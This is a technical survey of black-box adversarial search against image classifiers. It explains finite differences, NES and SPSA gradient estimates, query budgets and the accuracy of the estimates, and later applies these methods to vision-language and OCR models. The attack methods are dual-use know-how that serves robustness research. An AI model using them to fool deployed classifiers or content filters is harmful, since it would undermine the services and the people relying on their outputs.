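# Adversarial search by random sampling around an input: gradient estimates, query cost and reliability

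## Adversarial examples, query budgets and the cost of exhaustive search

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a permitted limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The usual target is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that a different class gets the highest score. Developers run such attacks on their own models to measure robustness, meaning how well the models withstand such changes to their inputs.

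An adversarial search looks for a change to an input that makes the model err. Many searches evaluate the model at random points near the input and use the results to choose the next move. They sample because there are far too many possible changes to check them all.

### The permitted changes and the loss

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give a definition that fits most work on images. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model predicts for an input $x$, and let $x_0$ be a clean input that the model classifies correctly. The neighbourhood of $x_0$ is the set of its permitted changed versions,

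$$N(x_0,\epsilon)=\{x:\ \|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon\},$$

and an adversarial example is any $x$ in that set with $f(x)\neq f(x_0)$. The bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance decides what the attacker may do. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes the neighbourhood a cube around the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon=0.05$, every value may move by up to a twentieth of the range, all of them at once. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance. It makes the neighbourhood a round ball, in which a large change to one pixel uses up allowance that other pixels could have had.

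A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no permitted input lies halfway between two tokens. The neighbourhood of a text is therefore a finite list, such as all texts that differ from the original in one token.

A distance ball around an input only roughly captures which changes people can't see. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel is invisible to a person but produces a large $\ell_2$ distance, while some noise on a uniform surface is easy to see but stays inside the ball. A model might withstand every change in the ball and still fail on the shifted image, so a robustness figure applies only to the neighbourhood for which it was computed.

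To search a neighbourhood, the attacker wants more guidance than "still correct" or "now wrong". The loss $L(x',y)$ provides it: a number that measures how wrong the model's output on $x'$ is when the correct label is $y$. One common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. Another is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which rises past zero at the moment the model changes its answer. (Fu and colleagues write it with the opposite sign and minimise it, which comes to the same thing.) Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, state the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

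$$\max_{x'}\ L(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

This is the untargeted version of the attack, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and the loss measures how close the model is to predicting that class.

An attacker needs only one point where the model errs, which need not be the true maximum. It is harder for a developer to declare an input safe, because the model may still err at a point the search missed.

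### Following the gradient

With full access to the model, the standard method is projected gradient ascent. The literature usually calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the natural attack for anyone who can compute gradients. One step, in the version for a cube, is

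$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right).$$

The attacker starts with the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The sign function then replaces each slope with $+1$ or $-1$, and the attacker moves every coordinate by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. Finally, the projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the nearest place in the neighbourhood, which for a cube means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.02$, two upward steps bring it to 0.54. A third would bring it to 0.56, so the projection sets it to 0.55. A further clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

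Among all moves that change no coordinate by more than a fixed amount, the sign vector has the largest inner product with the gradient. To a first approximation, it therefore raises the loss the most, even though it discards the sizes of the slopes. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the corresponding move is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ to a corner of the cube.

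Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the worst case, because a neural network's loss surface has many local maxima and the search stops at whichever one it reaches. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better maxima, but conceded that isolated higher ones could exist.

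### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker submits an input and receives the model's scores, and can compute the loss from them but not its gradient. With label-only access, the attacker receives only the predicted label. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input. When queries are scarce or impossible, the attacker can build a surrogate model, attack it with gradients, and hope that the result also fools the target.

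Real services do not always fit these categories. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only some of the top classes, and photo applications that attached labels without scores. They also measured how limiting this information affected a targeted attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% and needed a median of 49,624. With only the label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images and needed a median of 2.7 million.

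Attacks now need far fewer queries, but the number still varies widely by type. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks require thousands. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes some score-based attacks that estimate the gradient from the scores and others, such as Square Attack, that try random changes and keep those that help.

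Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that query attacks are much of a threat, because services limit the rate of queries and may block strange inputs, and because someone who fools a remote model affects only the answers to their own submissions. That last point is weaker for a content filter, where the person who submits the picture gains from a wrong answer. It also matters little to a developer who attacks their own model to measure its robustness, although every evaluation still takes compute.

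### Why nobody searches everywhere

Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in many of these experiments, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 input values. If an attacker searches only the corners of the permitted cube, where every value moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$, there are $2^{268,203}$ corners to check, a number with more than 80,000 digits. Checking them all could still miss the highest loss, since a nonlinear model may reach it away from the corners.

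Sampling points at random from the cube works no better. Scaling a region by a factor $r$ in each of $d$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $r^d$, so a sub-cube half as wide fills only $2^{-268,203}$ of the cube, and a uniform sample will in practice never land there. Text neighbourhoods start smaller but grow quickly with the number of tokens changed. A 20-token passage with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million variants that differ in one token and more than 400 billion that differ in two.

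The obvious retreat is to give up on covering the neighbourhood and reconstruct the gradient from queries. Finite differences do this one coordinate at a time. The attacker adds a small amount $h$ to coordinate $i$, leaves the others alone, and computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. One query at the starting point and one per coordinate make 268,204 queries for a single gradient, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry calculate. A more accurate version queries on both sides of the point and needs 536,406. At ten milliseconds per evaluation the two-sided version takes about an hour and a half. At the price that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged in 2018, 2.40 US dollars per 1,000 queries, the one-sided version costs roughly 640 dollars. Gradient ascent then takes one step and needs a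 new gradient.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first attack based on coordinate-wise differences. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimisation from function values alone. To reduce the number of queries, each iteration picked 128 coordinates at random, estimated their slopes by two-sided differences and updated only those. For ImageNet, the attack also reduced the number of variables by searching for a coarse 32 × 32 × 3 pattern and enlarging it to the size of the image. It minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original and a term that penalised failure, rather than enforcing a fixed limit on the distance.

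With at most 1,500 iterations per image, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of the test images, compared with 100% for a white-box attack, and its changes were about three times as large. Chen and colleagues note that this takes only 192,000 slope estimates, fewer than the image has input values. But each estimate takes two evaluations, so the limit was 384,000 queries per image. In a deliberately hard targeted case, getting the model to classify a bagel as a grand piano, ZOO found its first valid adversarial example after 15,227 iterations.

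### Older roots

Engineers met the same obstacle decades earlier when tuning systems whose formulas they did not know. In the early 1950s, Robbins and Monro founded stochastic approximation, the theory of step-by-step optimisation from noisy measurements, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz adapted it to finite differences. The finite-difference method also needs more measurements per step as the number of parameters grows.

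One alternative was to search without a gradient. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed a random method for controlling systems with many parameters and a device to carry it out, and published a mathematical analysis in 1963. In its basic form, the search tries a random point at a fixed distance from the current one, moves there if the result is better, and otherwise stays where it is. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, report Rastrigin's finding that this rule makes faster progress on a linear function than adjusting one coordinate at a time. But they also cite experiments in which coordinate-wise search converged faster near a local minimum.

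Random search cannot guarantee finding the minimum of every function. For example, if a function equals $x^2$ everywhere except at $x=1$, where its value is $-10$, a search will find the minimum only if it happens to test that exact point. A search that samples only close to its current position can also get permanently stuck in a poor region.

The other solution was to keep using the gradient but estimate it from fewer measurements. In *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992), Spall perturbed all parameters at once, at random, and measured the function on both sides of the current point. Dividing the difference by each parameter's perturbation gives a crude estimate of every slope from two measurements, however many parameters there are. Others had already studied random directions, but Spall's version became widely used. *An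 Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) gives the example of timing a city's traffic signals. Changing one signal at a time would take years or decades of daily data, while changing all of them together takes several months.

According to the overview, under fairly general conditions, simultaneous perturbation also reaches the same accuracy as coordinate-wise differences in the same number of iterations, with $p$ times fewer measurements for $p$ parameters. This result is based on theory about long runs. Spall cautions that such convergence rates may not describe short runs, and an attack with a few hundred steps in 268,203 dimensions is very short.

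### Budgets and the price of a good direction

A query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may spend on one input. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states the usual convention that an attack counts as a failure on an input if it runs out of budget. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, and robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack succeeds on 30 of those 80, the success rate is 37.5% and the robust accuracy is 50%.

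Neither number means much without the query budget. The 99.2% success rate above came from an attack that estimates the gradient along random directions, with a cap of a million queries. Under a cap of 10,000, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that the same kind of attack failed on 22.2% of images in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, even though any wrong label counted as success. Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. One of the improved attacks in *Prior Convictions* averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than the older method's 1,735, but it failed half as often and averaged only 1,214 on the images that the older method could solve.

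An attacker with a fixed query budget has to decide how many queries to use on each step. Ilyas and colleagues note that a budget of $L$ queries, with $N$ queries for each gradient estimate, allows $L/N$ steps. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can take ten steps at 1,000 queries each, or 200 steps at 50. Using fewer queries per step allows more steps but makes the direction of each one less reliable.

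Early evidence suggested that a gradient estimate made with few queries could be accurate enough for an attack. *Prior Convictions* took the true gradient signs for a random 20% of coordinates, set the rest by coin flip, and made a single step of size 0.05. About 60% of all the signs were correct, since half of the coin flips were right by chance. The step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

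## Estimating a gradient from random points

If a rough gradient is enough for an attack, the attacker can change all the input values at once, as Spall did with his parameters, instead of one at a time. The attacker tests, say, 50 random directions, measures the slope of the loss along each, and combines the 50 slopes into an estimate of the whole gradient, even if the input has 268,203 values.

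The best-known approach comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation methods that need only function values. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a simple version to train networks to play Atari games by randomly changing the networks' weights. Ilyas and colleagues applied the same version to pixels in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

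### From an averaged loss to a formula

NES replaces the loss at $x$ with the average loss at random points around it. Let $u$ be a vector of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each input value, and let $\sigma$ be the sampling radius. The averaged loss is

$$F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[L(x+\sigma u)\right].$$

Salimans and colleagues describe the smoothed function as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original function $L$. It has a gradient even where $L$ has jumps, and the attacker can estimate that gradient without differentiating the model.

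To see how, write $z=x+\sigma u$ for the random test point and $\pi(z|x)$ for its probability density, a Gaussian bell centred on $x$. Then $F_\sigma(x)=\int L(z)\,\pi(z|x)\,dz$. Moving $x$ moves the bell but leaves the loss at any fixed point $z$ unchanged, so the derivative falls only on $\pi$:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x)=\int L(z)\,\nabla_x\pi(z|x)\,dz=\int L(z)\,\pi(z|x)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(z|x)\,dz .$$

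The second equality is the log-derivative identity, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which follows from the chain rule for the logarithm. It turns the integral back into an average over test points, and an attacker can approximate an average by sampling. For the Gaussian, $\log\pi$ equals $-\|z-x\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(z-x)/\sigma^2=u/\sigma$. Therefore

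$$\nabla F_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\right].$$

To estimate the gradient without using the model's own, the attacker draws random directions from the input, multiplies each by the loss at the point it leads to, and averages the results. Directions that raise the loss therefore get more weight.

Full NES methods also adapt the width and shape of the Gaussian they sample from, and they follow the "natural" gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution. When the Gaussian has the same fixed width $\sigma$ in every direction, the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $\sigma^2$. Both point in the same direction, so attacks omit the correction.

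### Why the test points come in mirrored pairs

The last formula gives very noisy estimates when used directly. Suppose the loss at $x$ is 2, the gradient has length 1 and $\sigma=0.001$. Each direction then gets a weight of about $2/0.001=2{,}000$ just because the loss is not zero, while the slope along it contributes only about 1. These large terms would cancel over infinitely many random directions, but 50 directions leave a large random error. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the variance of this estimator grows without bound as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

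The remedy is to test each direction together with its opposite. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling, and the evolution-strategies literature calls it mirrored sampling. Since $-u$ is exactly as likely as $u$, pairing them leaves the expected value alone, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i .$$

A Taylor expansion explains the gain. With $g$ for the true gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

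$$L(x\pm\sigma u)=L(x)\pm\sigma\,g\cdot u+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,u^\top H u\pm\dots$$

Subtracting one side from the other removes $L(x)$, the source of the 2,000s, and the curvature term, which is the same on both sides. Dividing by $2\sigma$ then leaves the slope $g\cdot u$ plus an error that shrinks with $\sigma^2$.

In pseudocode:

```
estimate_gradient(L, x, σ, n):
    g ← vector of d zeros
    repeat n times:
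        u ← d independent standard normal draws
        g ← g + (L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) · u     (two queries)
    return g / (2nσ)
```

The attacker then runs projected gradient ascent with the result in place of the true gradient.

Each direction takes two queries, so $n=50$ means 100 queries per estimate. Published settings can be ambiguous on this point. Ilyas and colleagues report a population of 50. Their text defines a population of $n$ as $n/2$ directions and their mirror images, which would be 25 pairs, or 50 queries. But their pseudocode draws $n$ directions and queries both sides of each, which would take 100 queries.

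### One-sided differences and random signs

Another way to remove the 2,000s is to query the current point once and subtract its loss from every test value:

$$\hat g_{\text{one-sided}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i .$$

The expected value is still $\nabla F_\sigma(x)$, because the directions average to zero and $L(x)$ is a constant. This version needs $n+1$ queries instead of $2n$, so 100 queries cover 99 directions rather than 50. If the loss is close to linear around $x$, the one-sided version uses queries more efficiently.

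However, it keeps the curvature term, which can be large in high dimensions. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds the error of a one-sided slope along a direction of length 1 by $K\mu/2$, where $\mu$ is the distance to the test point and $K$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A Gaussian direction has length about $\sqrt d$, so for $\sigma=0.001$ and $d=268{,}203$ the bound becomes about $134K$, compared with a typical slope of $\|g\|$. A real loss rarely curves that strongly in every direction at once, so the choice between the two versions depends on the model.

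Spall's simultaneous perturbation method (SPSA) gives nearly the same estimator as NES, but it divides the difference between the two losses by each coordinate's own change. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA in an attack with directions made of random $+1$s and $-1$s. They avoided Gaussian directions because SPSA divides by the entries, and a Gaussian entry can be arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing by $+1$ or $-1$ is the same as multiplying by it, so with these directions the SPSA formula is the NES formula with a different choice of $u$.

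Many other distributions of $u$ would also work. *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization* (2018) gives the general condition $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]=I$, which means that the entries of $u$ are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. For a linear loss, the average of $(g\cdot u)\,u$ is then $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,g=g$. Uesato and colleagues compared their attack with NES and ZOO and concluded that the choice among such methods matters relatively little.

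### Choosing the sampling radius

The estimate's error comes from bias and variance. The bias is the difference between the gradient of the averaged loss, which the method estimates, and the true gradient of $L$. The variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one random draw to the next. Sampling more directions reduces the variance but not the bias, which depends on $\sigma$ and on errors in the returned losses.

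If $\sigma$ is too small, the two losses in a pair are almost equal, and any error in them gets divided by a tiny number. Berahas and colleagues work out the balance. If each query returns the loss with an error of at most $\nu$, the bias is at most

$$\sqrt d\left(K\sigma+\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term grows with the radius and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at $\sigma=\sqrt{\nu/K}$. With errors of up to one millionth and $K=1$, that gives $\sigma=0.001$, which is also the value Ilyas and colleagues used on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Even at this radius, the bound is $2\sqrt{dK\nu}$, about 1 for an Inception-v3 input. In the worst case, errors of a millionth in the loss could make the error in the estimate as large as a gradient of length 1. Ordinary rounding errors are less coordinated than in that worst case, but the bound explains why a search can stall where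 the loss is nearly flat.

Rounding the input can erase the random changes used to estimate the gradient. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a multiple of 1/255, so a service that accepts only such files receives rounded values. With $\sigma=0.001$, a value that starts at one of these multiples moves to another only if its standard normal draw exceeds about 1.96 in absolute value. About 95% of the changes therefore disappear before the model receives the image.

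A large radius avoids these problems but averages away the detail. If the loss has a sine-wave ripple of wavelength $w$ along some direction, Gaussian averaging with radius $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's height by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/w^2)$. At a radius of half a wavelength, less than 1% of the ripple is left, and the estimate describes only the broader slope. This can help the attacker if the ripple would have misled the search, but it does harm if the only adversarial examples lie in a narrow peak that the average flattens.

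The same radius can mean different distances in different papers. A Gaussian direction in 268,203 dimensions is about 518 units long, so $\sigma=0.001$ puts the test points about 0.52 from $x$ in Euclidean distance, although a typical pixel value changes by only 0.001. Other attacks scale their directions to length 1. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) shows that the error bounds for the two kinds of direction have the same order if the Gaussian radius is $1/\sqrt d$ times the radius used with unit-length directions.

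### How closely the estimate matches the true gradient

Suppose the loss is exactly linear near $x$, so that the sampling radius does not matter, and every query is exact. Each mirrored pair then measures its slope without error, and

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

The average of $\hat g$ is $g$. To find the scatter, take a single direction and rotate the coordinates so that $g$ lies along the first axis. The estimate from that direction is $\|g\|u_1u$, where $u_1$ is the first entry of $u$, and its squared length is $\|g\|^2u_1^2(u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_d^2)$. For standard normal draws, $u_1^4$ averages 3 and each of the other $d-1$ products averages 1, which makes $(d+2)\|g\|^2$ in total. Subtracting the squared length of the average leaves a mean squared error of $(d+1)\|g\|^2$ for one direction. Averaging $n$ independent directions divides this by $n$, which gives the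 formula that Berahas and colleagues derive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The mean squared length of $\hat g$ is therefore $\|g\|^2(n+d+1)/n$, while its inner product with $g$ averages $\|g\|^2$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}} .$$

The formula is approximate because it uses a ratio of averages in place of the average of the ratio. It is about 25% too high with one direction and off by about half a percent with 50. For random $\pm1$ vectors, the formula has $d-1$ where the Gaussian case has $d+1$, a difference too small for an attacker to notice.

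For Inception-v3, with $d=268{,}203$, $n=50$ directions give a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{50/268{,}254}\approx0.014$ between the estimate and the true gradient, an angle of 89.2 degrees. Raising $n$ to 8,192 brings the cosine to 0.17 and the angle to 80 degrees, but requires 16,384 queries for a single step. In this range the cosine grows with the square root of $n$, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 89,000 directions.

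Attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ cube use only the signs of the estimate. If all the true slopes were equal in size, an estimate from 50 random directions would have about 50.5% of the signs right, and one from 8,192 would have about 57%. Reaching the 60% in the one-step experiment of *Prior Convictions* would require about 17,000 directions. An attack that samples 50 directions per step can still succeed because small gains along the true gradient add up over many steps.

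Gradients are much easier to estimate for smaller images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, or 3,072 values, so 50 random directions give a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the true gradient, and 8,192 give 0.85. Using 8,192 directions is wasteful, though, because coordinate-wise differences would recover the exact gradient of a linear loss with 3,073 queries.

Berahas and colleagues are sceptical of random directions for this reason. For each of several sample sizes, they made 10,000 estimates of the gradient of a linear function of 32 variables. With 128 directions, four times the number of variables, the error was below half the gradient's length in only about half of the estimates. They conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation methods such as line search. Those methods need an estimate accurate in both length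 and direction, but an attack that uses only the signs of the estimate's components, or rescales its step, doesn't need the length to be accurate.

When $n$ is small, the formula makes $\hat g$ much too long, by a factor of about 73 at $n=50$ on Inception-v3. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless give a bound that keeps the squared length of the estimate close to that of the true gradient, with a number of directions that does not grow with $d$. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeats this bound as a theoretical guarantee for its own attack. The bound is correct for the list of $n$ measured slopes, suitably scaled, but it cannot hold for $\hat g$ itself when $n$ is far below $d$. It is therefore no evidence that a few directions give an accurate gradient.

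### Whether a better formula could do more with the same queries

The $n$ measured slopes are $n$ linear equations for the unknown gradient, $u_i\cdot g=y_i$. With 50 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest one, which is the projection of $g$ onto the space that the tested directions span. If the matrix $A$ has the directions as its rows and $y$ lists the slopes, the two estimates are

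$$\hat g_{\text{LS}}=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}y,\qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}}=A^\top y .$$

NES adds up the directions, each weighted by its slope. Least squares also corrects for overlap between the directions, using $AA^\top$, the matrix of their inner products. Random directions in a high-dimensional space hardly overlap. When $d=268{,}203$, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.002. With the directions scaled to an average squared length of 1, $AA^\top$ is almost the identity matrix, so the correction has almost no effect.

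Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem in *Prior Convictions*. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$\langle\hat g_{\text{LS}},g\rangle-\langle\hat g_{\text{NES}},g\rangle\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac nd\,\log^3\frac np}\right)\|g\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $n/d$ does, so NES nearly matches least squares when there are far fewer directions than dimensions. But the bound is very loose at realistic sizes. For $d=300{,}000$ and $n=100$, the paper gives a bound of $\tfrac54\|g\|^2$, while the least-squares inner product cannot exceed $\|g\|^2$ and averages only about $\|g\|^2/3{,}000$.

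A result from Cheng and colleagues makes the comparison sharper. They prove that for $n$ random directions made exactly perpendicular to each other, the projection has an expected squared cosine similarity of $n/d$. Least squares has the same expected value for independent Gaussian directions, since they span an equally random space. On a linear loss, the two methods then compare as follows:

| Input values $d$ | Directions $n$ | Queries, mirrored | NES cosine | Least-squares cosine |
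|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268,203 | 50 | 100 | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |
| 268,203 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| 3,072 | 50 | 100 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.707 | 1 |

Least squares gives the attacker almost no advantage over NES on the large image. On the small image, with as many directions as input values, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while the NES estimate is still 45 degrees off.

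Ilyas and colleagues call NES optimal because of this near-equality. They seek a unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient, using a limited number of queries. For $n$ equal to $d$, they prove that least squares has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators if the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian. For $n$ far below $d$, they cite a result that the minimum-norm solution has the lowest variance among estimators that fit all the measurements exactly. Both results concern how to combine measured slopes into one gradient estimate, and neither shows that the whole attack uses as few queries as possible.

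The optimality also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes and successive steps have similar gradients, so an attacker can do better by using these patterns to choose directions. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) illustrates the extreme case. When the experimenters supplied the exact gradient in advance, random changes aligned with it consistently gave better estimates than Gaussian or uniform ones.

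### Models that answer in text

The estimator needs only a number for each query, so it also works when a model's output goes through non-differentiable steps. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses NES partly because its objective depends on parsing the model's text. Wang and colleagues used mirrored NES to find images that make vision-language models write longer answers, which increases the operator's computation. Their objective combined the answer's length with token probabilities. On one model, Flamingo, the attack made captions 128% longer on average, while plain Gaussian noise made them 4% shorter. The increase therefore depended on the estimated direction, not just on disturbing the image.

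In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case, attacking DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes pictures of documents, using only its finished transcriptions. They based their loss on the similarity between the transcriptions of the changed and original pages, calculated as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. This value is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they diverge, so the attack minimises it.

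Such a loss changes only when at least one character changes, so a mirrored pair of points contributes zero to the estimate if both are too close to the input to alter any character. The pipeline also rounded each image to 8 bits and saved it as a JPEG before the model read it, which can erase small changes. Sun and colleagues therefore planned to choose the radius by testing which changes survive, with candidates from $10^{-4}/255$ to $4/255$.

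Each step used eight queries to test four Gaussian directions and one to check the updated image. With an initial query for the clean page, twenty steps took at most 181 queries. Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step does not depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, and even on a perfectly linear loss, four directions would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of around 0.001 to the true gradient.

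With changes limited to 8/255 per value, none of the nine pages in the pilot reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less. The worst transcription failure was on a demonstration page outside the pilot, where the model got stuck in a loop, the transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity dropped to 0.057. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their planned comparisons with random noise, blur and JPEG compression alone, so the estimated gradient may have contributed little to this failure.

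## How estimation noise changes the path of the search

An attacker who samples 50 directions per step on an Inception-v3 image moves almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.014. The attack can still succeed because the small part of each step that follows the gradient points the same way every time, while the rest points in a new direction.

### Forward progress and sideways drift

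Suppose the loss is linear, so that the gradient is the same everywhere, and every step has length 1. Each step has a forward part along the gradient, of length $c$ (the cosine similarity), and a random sideways part of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. After $T$ steps, the forward parts add up to $cT$. The sideways parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add, and together they reach only about $\sqrt{T(1-c^2)}$. The cosine similarity between the whole path and the gradient is then

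$$c_T\approx\frac{cT}{\sqrt{c^2T^2+T(1-c^2)}} .$$

With $c=0.014$ and $T=100$, the attacker has moved 1.4 step lengths forward and 10 sideways, for an overall cosine of about 0.14, ten times that of a single step. Together, 100 steps with 50 directions each point as accurately as one estimate from 5,000 directions. The forward distance exceeds the sideways drift only after about 5,400 steps, or 536,000 queries, roughly as many as it takes to measure the exact gradient one coordinate at a time with two-sided differences.

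Movement perpendicular to the gradient does not change a linear loss and only makes the step longer. If the attacker moves by the gradient estimate without rescaling it, the expected gain equals that of a step along the exact gradient. With 50 directions, the actual gain typically varies by about 20% around that value, and the step is 73 times as long as the exact-gradient step.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, use a similar argument to explain why language models with billions of weights can be fine-tuned using function values alone. They point out that the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but that what matters is how a step changes the model's outputs. According to their analysis, the error in that change depends mainly on the number of directions and the size of the output, not on the number of weights. The argument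 applies only partly to attacks, because an attacker has to stay inside the neighbourhood of the input, while a developer's weights can drift a long way perpendicular to the gradient.

Mean squared error is a poor guide to whether a gradient estimate is useful. With few random directions, even the best-scaled estimate has a squared error almost as large as guessing that the gradient is zero. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless tests one random direction per step until it first fools the model, then uses more directions per step to shrink the change to the input. It needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO, although some of the reduction came from searching a space with fewer dimensions.

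The settings published for the NES attack in *Prior Convictions* allow a rough check of the linear picture. In the $\ell_2$ version, Ilyas and colleagues used ten queries per step, as five mirrored pairs, and steps of length 0.3. The attack fooled Inception-v3 on 65.6% of images, using an average of 2,938 queries per success, or about 294 steps. On a linear loss, that many steps would move the image about 0.4 along the gradient and 5 sideways. The permitted radius was 5, so the sideways drift used nearly all of it, and a white-box attacker could have made the same gain with a single step of 0.4. If the linear picture is even roughly right, the attack worked because these images were very easy to push over the decision boundary.

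### Steps that keep only the signs

For an attack in the $\ell_\infty$ cube, which uses only the signs of the estimate, suppose again that all $d$ true slopes have equal size, $\|g\|/\sqrt d$. The random error in each estimated slope is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about $\|g\|/\sqrt n$. The estimated sign is right unless the error outweighs the slope, so

$$P(\text{sign right})\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n/d}\right),$$

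where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This is where the earlier figure of 50.5% for 50 directions comes from.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) measured gradients on three image datasets and found that the slopes were concentrated around similar sizes, so the assumption of equal sizes is reasonable. Unequal sizes would help the attacker, because larger slopes are more likely to have their signs estimated correctly and contribute more to the loss.

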